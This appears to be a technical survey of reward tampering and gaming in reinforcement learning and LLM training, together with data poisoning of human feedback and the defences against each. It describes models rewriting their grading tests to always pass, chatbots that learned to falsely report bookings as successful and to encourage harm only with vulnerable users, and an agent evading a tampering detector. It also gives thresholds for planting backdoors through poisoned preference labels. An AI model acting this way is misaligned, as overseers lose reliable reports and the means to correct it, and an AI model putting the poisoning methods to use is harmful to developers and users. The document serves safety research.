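The line between gaming and tampering depends on what the designers took for granted. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) say an agent tampers if it breaks a condition that people relied on when they set up the reward, such as that nobody edits its code or falsifies the feedback behind it. A robot that turns its head also changes what the camera sees, but this isn't tampering because its designers expect it. Everitt and colleagues count the taped photograph as gaming too, since the scoring code still runs as written.

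An agent could interfere with the feedback channel at five points:

| Point in the channel | Example |
|---|---|
| The person judging | A personal assistant gets its user hooked on games, which makes the user's wishes easier to predict and satisfy |
| What that person sees | A booking assistant reports success after an error that the user can't see |
| The stored labels | An agent with access to the database deletes comparisons that it lost |
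| The reward model's code | A coding agent replaces the tests that grade its work with lines that always report success |
| The reported score | A game-playing agent uses a bug in Super Mario World to run its own code and raise the score |

Some of these examples are hypothetical, and others happened in experiments. The personal assistant is a thought experiment from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), and the deleted comparisons are also hypothetical. The Mario bug is real, but the agent that exploits it is imaginary. The booking assistant did learn to lie, in an experiment with simulated users described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a language model in training rewrote the function that tested its code, replacing the checks with print statements that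 always passed. The researchers had given the model write access so that they could study this behaviour.

Tampering can also outlast the episode in which it happens. Some agents improve themselves by rewriting the software around them, and later versions inherit the changes. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that a corrupted scoring script can then persist and that further failures can build on it.

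### Why learning the reward during training creates an incentive

Whether an agent tampers depends on its abilities and its incentives. It has an incentive to tamper when doing so raises the measured reward, because training will then strengthen the behaviour if the agent ever tries it. If the reward function is fixed, the agent can gain by corrupting the function's inputs or output, but not by influencing which function the system learns. If the system is still learning the reward function while the agent acts, the agent can also gain by steering the learning towards a function that is easier to satisfy.

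*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, and the child adopts the goal named by the first parent it asks. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines its own goal by choosing which parent to ask first.

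To state this exactly, let h be everything that happens in an episode and R a possible reward function. The learning process gives each R a probability P(R | h), and the average reward function it arrives at is

e(h) = sum over R of P(R | h) × R.

The process is unriggable if, from any point in the episode, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever the agent does. A stricter condition makes it uninfluenceable. Let μ be a possible environment, meaning one way the world might be. The condition requires fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

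P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in, but they have no effect on which reward function belongs to that environment.

If the child's parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, since each parent says "banker" half the time. But the child can still influence it. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child will become certain that either banking or medicine is right, depending on which parent it asks, and no fixed fact about that environment can make both conclusions correct.

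Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with money one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that asked nobody stayed evenly split between the two goals. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one and compared the ordinary agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked.

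| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Reward by its own measure | Its true reward | Comparison agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | –0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
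| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent walks to the mother for an answer that is always the same, because banking counts fully only after the agent hears it. In the second, the agent learns during training to avoid a question whose answer would reduce its reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the best agent accepts a guaranteed loss on every reward function it might end up with. For example, if asking the mother took away an extra point under both goals, the agent in the first row would still ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

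An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if the colour it plays wins. Before the toss, the agent can secretly swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but an agent that makes the swap earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

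Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This includes learning from continuous human feedback, which Ibarz and colleagues needed to close loopholes in Atari games. How much this matters probably depends on how far ahead the training algorithm assigns credit. If a chatbot is rewarded for each answer only by that answer's score, training does not reinforce the answer for its effect on later versions of the reward model. The risk is greater when a single episode is long enough for the agent to influence the reward model and then collect reward from the revised version.

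One remedy is to define the goal by what people would have said without the agent's influence. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote down an hour ago can't influence it. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour can write the note itself. An agent told to maximise what people would have written if they had never switched it on can't influence the reward either, because a note it writes is no evidence of what they would have written. Such an agent has to predict what people would have written, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it may ignore a real correction that people would not have made if the agent had stayed off. It also still has a reason to gather information, which could lead a capable agent to interrogate its user.

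### Planning with the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues analyse a simpler remedy that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite themselves. Let s₂, s₃ and s₄ be the next three states of the world, and r₂, r₃ and r₄ the reward functions in force when they occur. An ordinary agent at step 1 maximises

r₂(s₂) + r₃(s₃) + r₄(s₄),

so it can gain by changing the later functions. An agent that plans with its current reward function maximises

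r₁(s₂) + r₁(s₃) + r₁(s₄).

Replacing r₃ with a function that always gives the maximum score adds nothing to this total.

They illustrate the difference with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function wrongly gives +1 for each rock and –1 for each diamond. The user corrects both settings when the agent passes, and the agent can also flip either setting by standing on it. An ordinary agent's best policy is to set both to +1 and collect everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it then receives 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

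Planning with the current reward function removes the agent's reason to set both settings to +1, but whether it accepts correction depends on how it expects to behave later. An agent that anticipates the effect of a correction will avoid the user and gather rocks, because collecting diamonds later would score lower under its present, mistaken function. An agent that plans as if its present function will guide all its future actions has no reason to avoid the user or flip the settings, so it passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues note that the first agent has an advantage where accidental changes are the greater danger, because it protects its reward function from them. The second agent is the better choice for a reward model that people expect to improve.

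The guarantee for that agent holds only if the reward function does not affect the world directly and scores the state of the world without regard to its own later settings. The first condition can fail if others can read the reward function, because an agent might then change the function to persuade them that it will cooperate.

Planning with the current reward function also doesn't protect the function's inputs from tampering. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination and stops driving. They suggest having the reward function score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw sensor readings. If the car can predict what its passengers will see when they open the door, its beliefs about where it is are more accurate than the GPS reading. This works only if the reward function can interpret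 those beliefs correctly, which is hard to ensure in a neural network.

The analysis is theoretical, and a language model trained by policy gradients may never plan with an explicit reward function. Developers can get part of the benefit by freezing the reward model for each round of training, as in batched collection. Events in a rollout then can't change the function that scores it, provided the agent has no access to the reward model itself.

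### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to train an agent that can corrupt its own feedback, so that an action gains no advantage from the corruption it causes.

The method starts with a person rating how much they approve of a possible action, taking its long-term consequences into account. Training then favours the actions with the highest immediate approval, so the agent gains nothing from setting up an opportunity to tamper with its feedback later. It can still gain if an action available now raises its own rating.

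Decoupling deals with that case by having the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy in each situation. The agent carries out one of them, while the software asks the person about the other and uses the answer to make that action more or less likely.

Suppose the agent can pick an apple, which has an approval of 1, or push a block, which has an approval of 0. Pushing the block also adds 10 to whatever feedback the software reads next. These are the possible readings:

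| | Agent picks the apple | Agent pushes the block |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the apple | 1 | 11 |
| Question about the block | 0 | 10 |

In ordinary learning, feedback covers only the action the agent took, so the reading is 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, and the agent learns to push the block. With decoupling, the action asked about can differ from the action taken, so all four cases occur. If the agent is equally likely to take either action, the average reading is (1 + 11)/2 = 6 for the apple and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for the block, so training favours the apple. If the agent pushes the block with probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p and 10p, so the gap is always 1, the true difference in approval.

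The general proof is short. Let k be the action in question and c the amount that tampering adds to the feedback. The policy-gradient update is proportional to

(approval of k + c) × gradient of log π(k).

Because c depends only on the action the agent carries out, it is independent of k. Its average contribution is therefore the average of c, multiplied by the average gradient of log π(k). That average gradient is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. So on average, the agent learns as if nobody had tampered. Individual readings still vary more than they would without tampering, so learning may take more samples.

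### The REALab experiment

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world, to test such methods. Most simulators send the reward to the learning algorithm through a channel the agent can't tamper with. REALab stores it in the world as the distance between two blocks. The software sets the reward by moving one block, and the learning algorithm then reads the distance. The agent can push or throw either block. Moving one corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading.

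In Uesato and colleagues' main task, small apples in a large room were worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor unlocked a door to a large apple that was worth 10 and ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Some agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and others used policy gradients.

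| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |

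The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than one would expect by accident. Most of the improvement came from training on approval, before any decoupling. Agents trained on approval of the actions they took tampered only when they encountered a block while collecting apples. Approval alone may therefore be enough when opportunities to tamper are far from the agent's normal work, which is not the case for a coding agent whose tests are in the folder it is editing.

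The researchers also tried penalising the standard agent whenever a trained detector spotted tampering, but the agent learned to get around the detector.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts the feedback by the same amount regardless of which action the question is about. Suppose instead that pushing the block adds 10 only to feedback about pushing the block. Feedback about the apple is then always 1, while feedback about the block averages 10p, where p is the probability that the agent pushes the block. If p is 50%, that average is 5 and training favours the block. If p is below 10%, the average is below 1 and training still favours the apple. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can work under weaker assumptions when tampering is rare enough, but they did not prove it.

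They also assume accurate approval. In the experiment, approval came from a network already trained on the protected reward, and most agents took about 100 million steps. People could not answer that many questions, and they would find it harder to judge an action whose results they never see. Each result is an average of only two training runs, though the runs agreed closely for most methods. The experiment shows that decoupling can remove a tampering incentive in a demanding simulation, but how much effort this would take with human judges remains unknown.

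Decoupling is particularly difficult with text because a persuasive answer raises its own rating without affecting anyone's opinion of the alternatives. Withholding the answer from users doesn't help if the person judging it has to read it.

### Language models trained on user ratings

Williams and colleagues studied the effects of training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users. Such ratings are free for a company to collect and reflect each user's own tastes. The researchers used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and had other language models play the users and supply the ratings. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on the ratings.

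Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had safety training. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted support for it. On political questions, it learned to agree with extreme views. In the booking task, an error always prevented the booking. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

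In the first therapy experiment, every user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made only some users do so and gave the chatbot background details about each user's character. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations from such a system has a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

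The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even up to 75% of the training set, improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying that the booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

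The researchers designed the simulated users to give exploitable ratings, so the experiment can't show how common such ratings would be among real people. It does show that a small group of these users can be enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, learned it too. Paid raters are a safer source, because the agent usually has no information about the person who will judge it. That protection is weaker when raters chat with the model themselves, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did. Paid raters can still be misled. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real raters by Wen and others, in which RLHF led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

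In simple tests, more recent models can also earn high reward for apparent success while doing worse at the intended task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts for language models a game in which the agent has to water tomatoes but is rewarded for tomatoes that look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 on this visible reward but only 3.4 on the intended measure, while one version of Qwen3 scored 5.0 on both. The prompts did not state the goal, so the gap may partly reflect confusion about the task. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward in several such games, the gap widened.

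### Measuring whether a model aims at its grader

An agent that pursues whatever its grader rewards may be more likely to tamper with its feedback, but it is hard to identify. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) observes that such an agent behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers have to make the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's.

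Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbook passages, in which graders reward one style of computer code and users prefer another. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The grader gap is

how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does,

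where the style is the one that graders reward in the first set of documents. If the first copy uses it in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap near zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap. Comparing two copies helps to rule out the possibility that the documents merely brought the style to the model's attention.

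The researchers applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The late version's honesty also depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents used in training had a much larger effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did.

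To check the measure, the team tested models that other researchers had trained to game rewards. The gap was 86 points for one based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for a second model, based on Kimi K2.5. This matched its developers' view that it had learned to game rewards less thoroughly.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader's preferences, though the trend comes from a single training run. The trend is not evidence of tampering, since a model can follow its grader's preferences without interfering with anything. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

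In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for reward hacking, their term for gaming and tampering together, as "weakly plausible". They based the rating on two studies, which found that simple gaming can develop into tampering but rarely does. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability estimate. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it is of little use for judging the most capable agents of late 2026.

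### Engineering requirements

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to keep working as agents become more capable, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most barriers. But isolation takes little effort, and it stops the simplest forms of tampering whatever the agent's incentives. *From Rebound to Remedy*, which studies changes to a model's internal workings, notes that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than making such changes.

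Scoring should run where the agent has no permissions. When a rollout ends, software should stop the agent's process, copy the output to another machine and score it there with a clean copy of the tests. The agent should not be able to write to the process that passes the score to the training algorithm. If an agent can rewrite its own software, the scoring code must stay outside the part it can edit, and developers should check before each round that the scoring code hasn't changed.

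Stored labels also need write protection. The database should accept new judgements but never overwrite old ones, so that each correction is a new record with a name and date. The agent should have no credentials for the database. Separate defences are needed against people who attack the database, because some of them have legitimate access.

The agent also shouldn't control which of its outputs people judge. Leike and colleagues would like agents to help decide when they need feedback, which could save human time. But Armstrong and colleagues' agent learned to avoid a question when the answer would have lowered its reward. Separate software should therefore choose a random sample of outputs for people to judge, and any requests from the agent should be added to that sample.

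Judges need to see what actually happened. For a booking, they should see the airline's confirmation or the error message beside the assistant's account. For code, they should see test results from the isolated machine. When consequences take time to appear, as with a trip, a rating given afterwards is more useful than one given at the end of the chat. Developers who train on user ratings should also read highly rated conversations from the training data, grouped by type of user, because a random sample or a standard benchmark can miss behaviour that the agent shows to only 2% of people.

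## Protecting the feedback from hostile raters and users

Isolated scoring and write protection keep the agent away from the stored judgements, but they can't stop a paid rater from submitting false ones. A false label arrives through the proper interface in a valid format, and it looks like an honest mistake or a difference in taste. Security researchers call the planting of false training data "data poisoning".

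### Who can supply false judgements

| Person | What they can reach | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | Their own labels, and the prompts if raters write them | Revenge for a grievance, or a hidden way around the model's safety training |
| Labelling contractor's staff | Labels from many raters, before the developer sees them | To pass off cheap work as careful work, or to serve an outside paymaster |
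| Someone who alters a public preference dataset | Prompts, answers and labels in every copy that developers download | Praise for a product or a political cause |
| Ordinary user whose ratings enter training | Their own prompts and ratings, but not the text of the answers | To spread a false claim, or to make mischief |

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on hidden changes to AI systems, consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They doubt that criminals will attempt this, because ransomware and theft pay better. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, see a strong commercial motive, since a marketing team would gain from a chatbot that praises its product. These are judgements about motive, whereas the evidence on what an attack could achieve comes from simulations, mostly with altered public datasets.

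### From the reward model to the agent

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a hostile rater who wants to plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They took about 42,500 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, added a trigger word to some of the prompts and reversed the labels on those comparisons. They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and measured how often each one preferred the safer answer.

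| Share of comparisons poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 comparisons) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A developer would normally see the middle column, which shows no sign of the attack. Searching the data for harmful prompts would not reveal it either, because a harmlessness dataset is supposed to contain them.

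The backdoor survived reinforcement learning and corrupted the agent only when about 5% of the comparisons were false, ten times the share that broke the reward model. A share of 3% was enough if reinforcement learning ran for two passes instead of one, or if all the false labels concerned a single topic, though in the second case the harm stayed mostly within that topic. The agent was harder to corrupt partly because the attacker labels outputs for the reward model but does not control what the agent writes during reinforcement learning. The experiment made the attack easier because nobody checked the labels, one person both wrote each prompt and judged the answers, and the same prompts came up again in reinforcement learning.

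Training the agent directly on comparisons, as DPO does, gives a well-informed attacker more power. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) poisoned DPO using the same Anthropic data. When they chose comparisons to mislabel at random, the attack needed 4 to 5% of the data, about the same as in RLHF. Mislabelling the most influential comparisons did similar damage with 0.5%. In Rando and Tramèr's tests, a different selection method had little advantage over random choice. The DPO attacker needed access to a model trained on the clean data, and the influential comparisons differed between models. Without a trigger, even the selective attack needed false labels on about a quarter of the data.

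Further training can also amplify an attack. Baumgärtner and colleagues added altered comparisons, 1 to 5% of the total, that favoured answers mentioning a chosen company or cause in a chosen tone. They also added the altered answers to the supervised fine-tuning data, then trained the agent for three rounds on its own highest-scoring answers. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. In ten of the twelve cases with a positive tone, at least 95% of the agent's top answers ended up praising the target, even when the prompt was unrelated. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, but a developer who read a few outputs would notice the praise.

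The percentage of poisoned comparisons that makes an attack dangerous varies between models. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, planted names in 3% of the comparisons for 22 language models. The attack's trigger raised the average frequency of those names by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another, and larger models were not reliably safer. Without the trigger, most models' behaviour changed by less than 2%. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the comparisons produced the attacker's intended behaviour only 30% of the time in one model and 7% in another.

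### Users who change the model for everyone

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user, who can't edit a dataset or write the model's answers, can plant a false claim using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They trained models with 7 billion parameters directly on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the models then chose the attacker's false claim 51 to 65% of the time, up from 5%. Their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

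The effect was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The planted security flaw appeared in 60% of its code solutions, but the model did not repeat the false claims with this number of false ratings. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were false, planted content appeared in only 16% of open answers. With DPO in place of the main training method, the multiple-choice figure for the invented animal was only about 11%. None of these systems had a separate reward model, so the results don't show how well such an attack would work in the usual RLHF pipeline.

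In the multiple-choice tests, the number of false ratings mattered more than their share. A hundred false ratings about financial news, diluted with 10,000 ordinary ones, still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. This seems to conflict with theoretical work. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study a simplified form of DPO in which reversing one label always shifts the gradient of the total loss by a fixed amount, at most 2β in length. Let g be the gradient from the honest data at the agent that the attacker wants. Training settles on that agent only if the reversed labels cancel g, so the attacker needs at least

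|g| / (2β)

of them. With β = 0.1 and |g| = 40, for example, no attack with fewer than 200 reversed labels can fully succeed. Doubling the honest data with more of the same kind roughly doubles |g|, and so doubles this minimum.

The two results are compatible if the extra data is unrelated to the attacker's subject. Ten thousand ratings of recipes and essays do little to counter a false claim about share prices, so they need not increase |g|. Honest feedback protects the topics it covers, and a large dataset can still contain little about the topic someone wants to attack.

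### What one account controls

If a developer buys 100,000 comparisons, a full-time rater with a quota of 100 a day for 40 working days supplies 4,000 of them, or 4% of the total. The most prolific crowdworkers on Bai and colleagues' project also supplied about 4% of the data each, on average.

A cap on labels per account reduces this share. The last two columns of this table apply Rando and Tramèr's thresholds of 0.5% for the reward model and 5% for the agent.

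| Most labels per account | Share of the total | Raters needed for the project | Hostile accounts to reach 0.5% | Hostile accounts to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (quota only) | 4% | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| 500 | 0.5% | 200 | 1 | 10 |
| 250 | 0.25% | 400 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 | 50 |

The main cost of using more raters is training them. If each new rater needs five hours of paid training at $20 an hour, training 25 raters costs $2,500 and training 400 costs $40,000. The developer also loses the consistency that comes with long practice.

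A cap on each rater's share of the whole dataset can leave a small topic exposed. If only 5,000 of the comparisons concern medicine, a rater who uses all 250 of their labels on medicine controls 5% of them, so large or sensitive topics need their own caps. Caps on raters also don't protect against a contractor that supplies half the data and can alter 50,000 labels before delivery. The developer can limit that risk by using several contractors and having its own staff judge a sample of the comparisons again.

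User ratings need much lower caps, since 100 or 200 false ones were enough in Hillel and colleagues' tests. With a cap of ten per account, 200 ratings take 20 accounts, which is little protection if accounts are free. Bot checks alone won't prevent this. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes an October 2024 test in which 100 automated queries got past both bot checks on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on anonymous answers. Hiding which model wrote an answer is also weak protection, because *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that software can identify the model with very high accuracy.

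### Defences with experimental support

**Outlier checks by rater.** A single hostile label looks like noise, but a hundred from one account may form a pattern. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) simulated several kinds of troll, including some who called every message safe. Methods that considered all of a user's feedback together worked better than methods that assessed each item alone, and this held for conversations from Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3. One version, described in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), gives each item the score

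its own trust score + α × the sum of the trust scores of the same user's other items,

and removes items with low totals. Suppose two items both have a trust score of –0.2, and α is 0.1. If one user's other items add up to 10 and the other's to –10, the totals are 0.8 and –1.2, and only the second item goes.

These experiments covered only labels of safe and unsafe messages. The method also relies on trolls misbehaving often, so it may miss a rater who builds up a good record by being honest except when a trigger appears. Outlier checks can also discard the labels of honest minorities. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A person should therefore review a flagged account before its labels are removed.

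**Overlapping assignments.** If three randomly assigned raters judge each item and the majority decides, one hostile account can't win a vote unless an honest rater happens to agree with it. If 5% of raters are hostile and work together, they hold a majority on

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

of items. That is far below 5%, but slightly above the share that broke Rando and Tramèr's reward models. The protection costs three times as many judgements, and it disappears if raters can choose their items. Overlap also lets software estimate how each rater behaves. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) found that this could recover the right labels even when most users were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent. It worked less well when they answered at random, probably because software can reverse a consistent lie but can't get information from noise.

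Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend taking the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the supervised fine-tuning data. This requires a second dataset. When they had a clean reward model choose among answers from their poisoned agents, it seldom picked answers that mentioned the target until most of the available answers did. They did not train a new agent to test this defence.

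**Training methods that tolerate false labels.** A version of DPO designed for random label noise gave almost no protection in *PoisonBench*, which suggests that defences against honest error don't carry over to deliberate attacks. The method in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) drops or down-weights the K comparisons whose reversal would affect training most. Developers can find these comparisons without knowing which labels are false, but they need an upper limit on the number of false labels to set K. A cap on labels per account helps to establish that limit. With a cap of 250 and at most two hostile accounts, K is 500. The method also discards honest comparisons between very different answers, which biases training even without an attack. The guarantees apply to a simplified model, and the tests on other models were small.

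Filtering the text itself has limits. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a poisoned dataset that survived eleven defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. The result supports their advice to audit the trained model as well as its data, although the attack did not use preference labels.

### Good practice that still lacks a direct test

Hidden test items are common and catch careless raters, but they are much less likely to catch a selective attacker. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that many preference datasets contain more than 20% noise and that there is often no true answer to check against. If honest raters miss 20% of the hidden items, a hostile rater with the same error rate who also reverses 5% of all labels will miss 23%. On 40 hidden items, that is about nine misses instead of eight, a difference that could easily be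 due to chance. Using only items with obvious answers makes the test more sensitive, but *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) explains that standard quality checks are poorly suited to preference data.

Provenance records let developers repair the damage. For each label, developers should record the rater's account, the contractor, the date, the version of the instructions and the origin of the prompt. If an account turns out to be hostile, they can remove all its labels and retrain. For public datasets, a stored checksum shows whether a file has changed since someone reviewed it, but not whether it was sound to begin with. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such auditable records, and suspect that companies vet feedback data less strictly than text from the web. The records take up storage and staff time, and they contain personal data about raters that also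 needs protection.

The developer should quarantine new labels until someone has tested them. One test is to train a trial reward model with the new batch and another without it, then have people read the current agent's outputs on which the two models disagree most. This comparison might have caught Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack, which an ordinary accuracy check would have missed. In their experiments on Anthropic's data, clean reward models preferred the altered answer to the original 22% of the time, and poisoned ones did so 88% of the time. The comparison can't reveal a trigger that never appears in the test prompts. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives some theoretical support for checking each batch against earlier ones, provided that poisoned batches become rarer as a share of the total. Quarantine delays every round of feedback and adds the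 expense of training the trial models.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) advises developers to log who submits user ratings and how fast, and to watch for sudden shifts, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings from one region. A patient attacker with many accounts could evade these checks.

The safest course is not to train directly on raw user ratings. Developers can instead use them to find conversations worth examining, remove any instructions that look designed to produce a particular answer, and pay raters to judge the answers without seeing the user's rating. This also helps with ratings that are sincere but misleading, which were a problem in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 2025. However, developers have to pay for every judgement, and they lose some of what only the user knows, such as whether the advice worked. A language model may be poor at supplying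 that knowledge, since *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users notice things that models miss.

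## Catching errors in reward code and data formats

Even when labels are honest and well protected, a single mistake in how the developer's code uses them can produce a harmful agent. The mistake may go unnoticed because the reward can rise during training just as it does in a healthy run.

### The sign error of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy style. They instructed raters to treat any continuation with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and never choose it, however cheerful it was.

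During the project, someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The agent now received the highest reward for the text that raters liked least. It quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. OpenAI called the result "maximally bad output". The text was fluent, which surprised the researchers. They were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

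A reversed reward would normally produce gibberish, and the KL-penalised objective shows why. The reward for a rollout y is

R = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where r is the reward model's score and the second term is the KL penalty. Reversing all of R gives

−r(y) + β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

which pays the agent to drift. Even without that incentive, text falls apart once the penalty is gone. When the team trained a model for positive sentiment with no KL penalty, one sample included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

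Ziegler and colleagues explain the fluent text by saying that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. They don't show the faulty code, and the paper leaves open how a flipped penalty could have kept the text natural. The likeliest reading is that the bug reversed the penalty twice. If it reversed the penalty inside R and also reversed R as a whole, the agent trained on

−(r(y) + β log(π(y)/π₀(y))) = −r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

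The score has the wrong sign here, but the penalty's sign is back to normal. This reading also explains the paper's remark that flipping the reward usually produces incoherent text. Flipping R does usually have that effect, but flipping only the score would leave the penalty in place and the text fluent.

The software that adjusted β during the sentiment runs could not have fixed the text. It aimed for a KL divergence of 10 nats and multiplied β by a factor between 0.98 and 1.02 at each update, so β could never change sign. If the penalty had been rewarding drift, the software would have responded to too much drift by raising β, which would have increased that reward.

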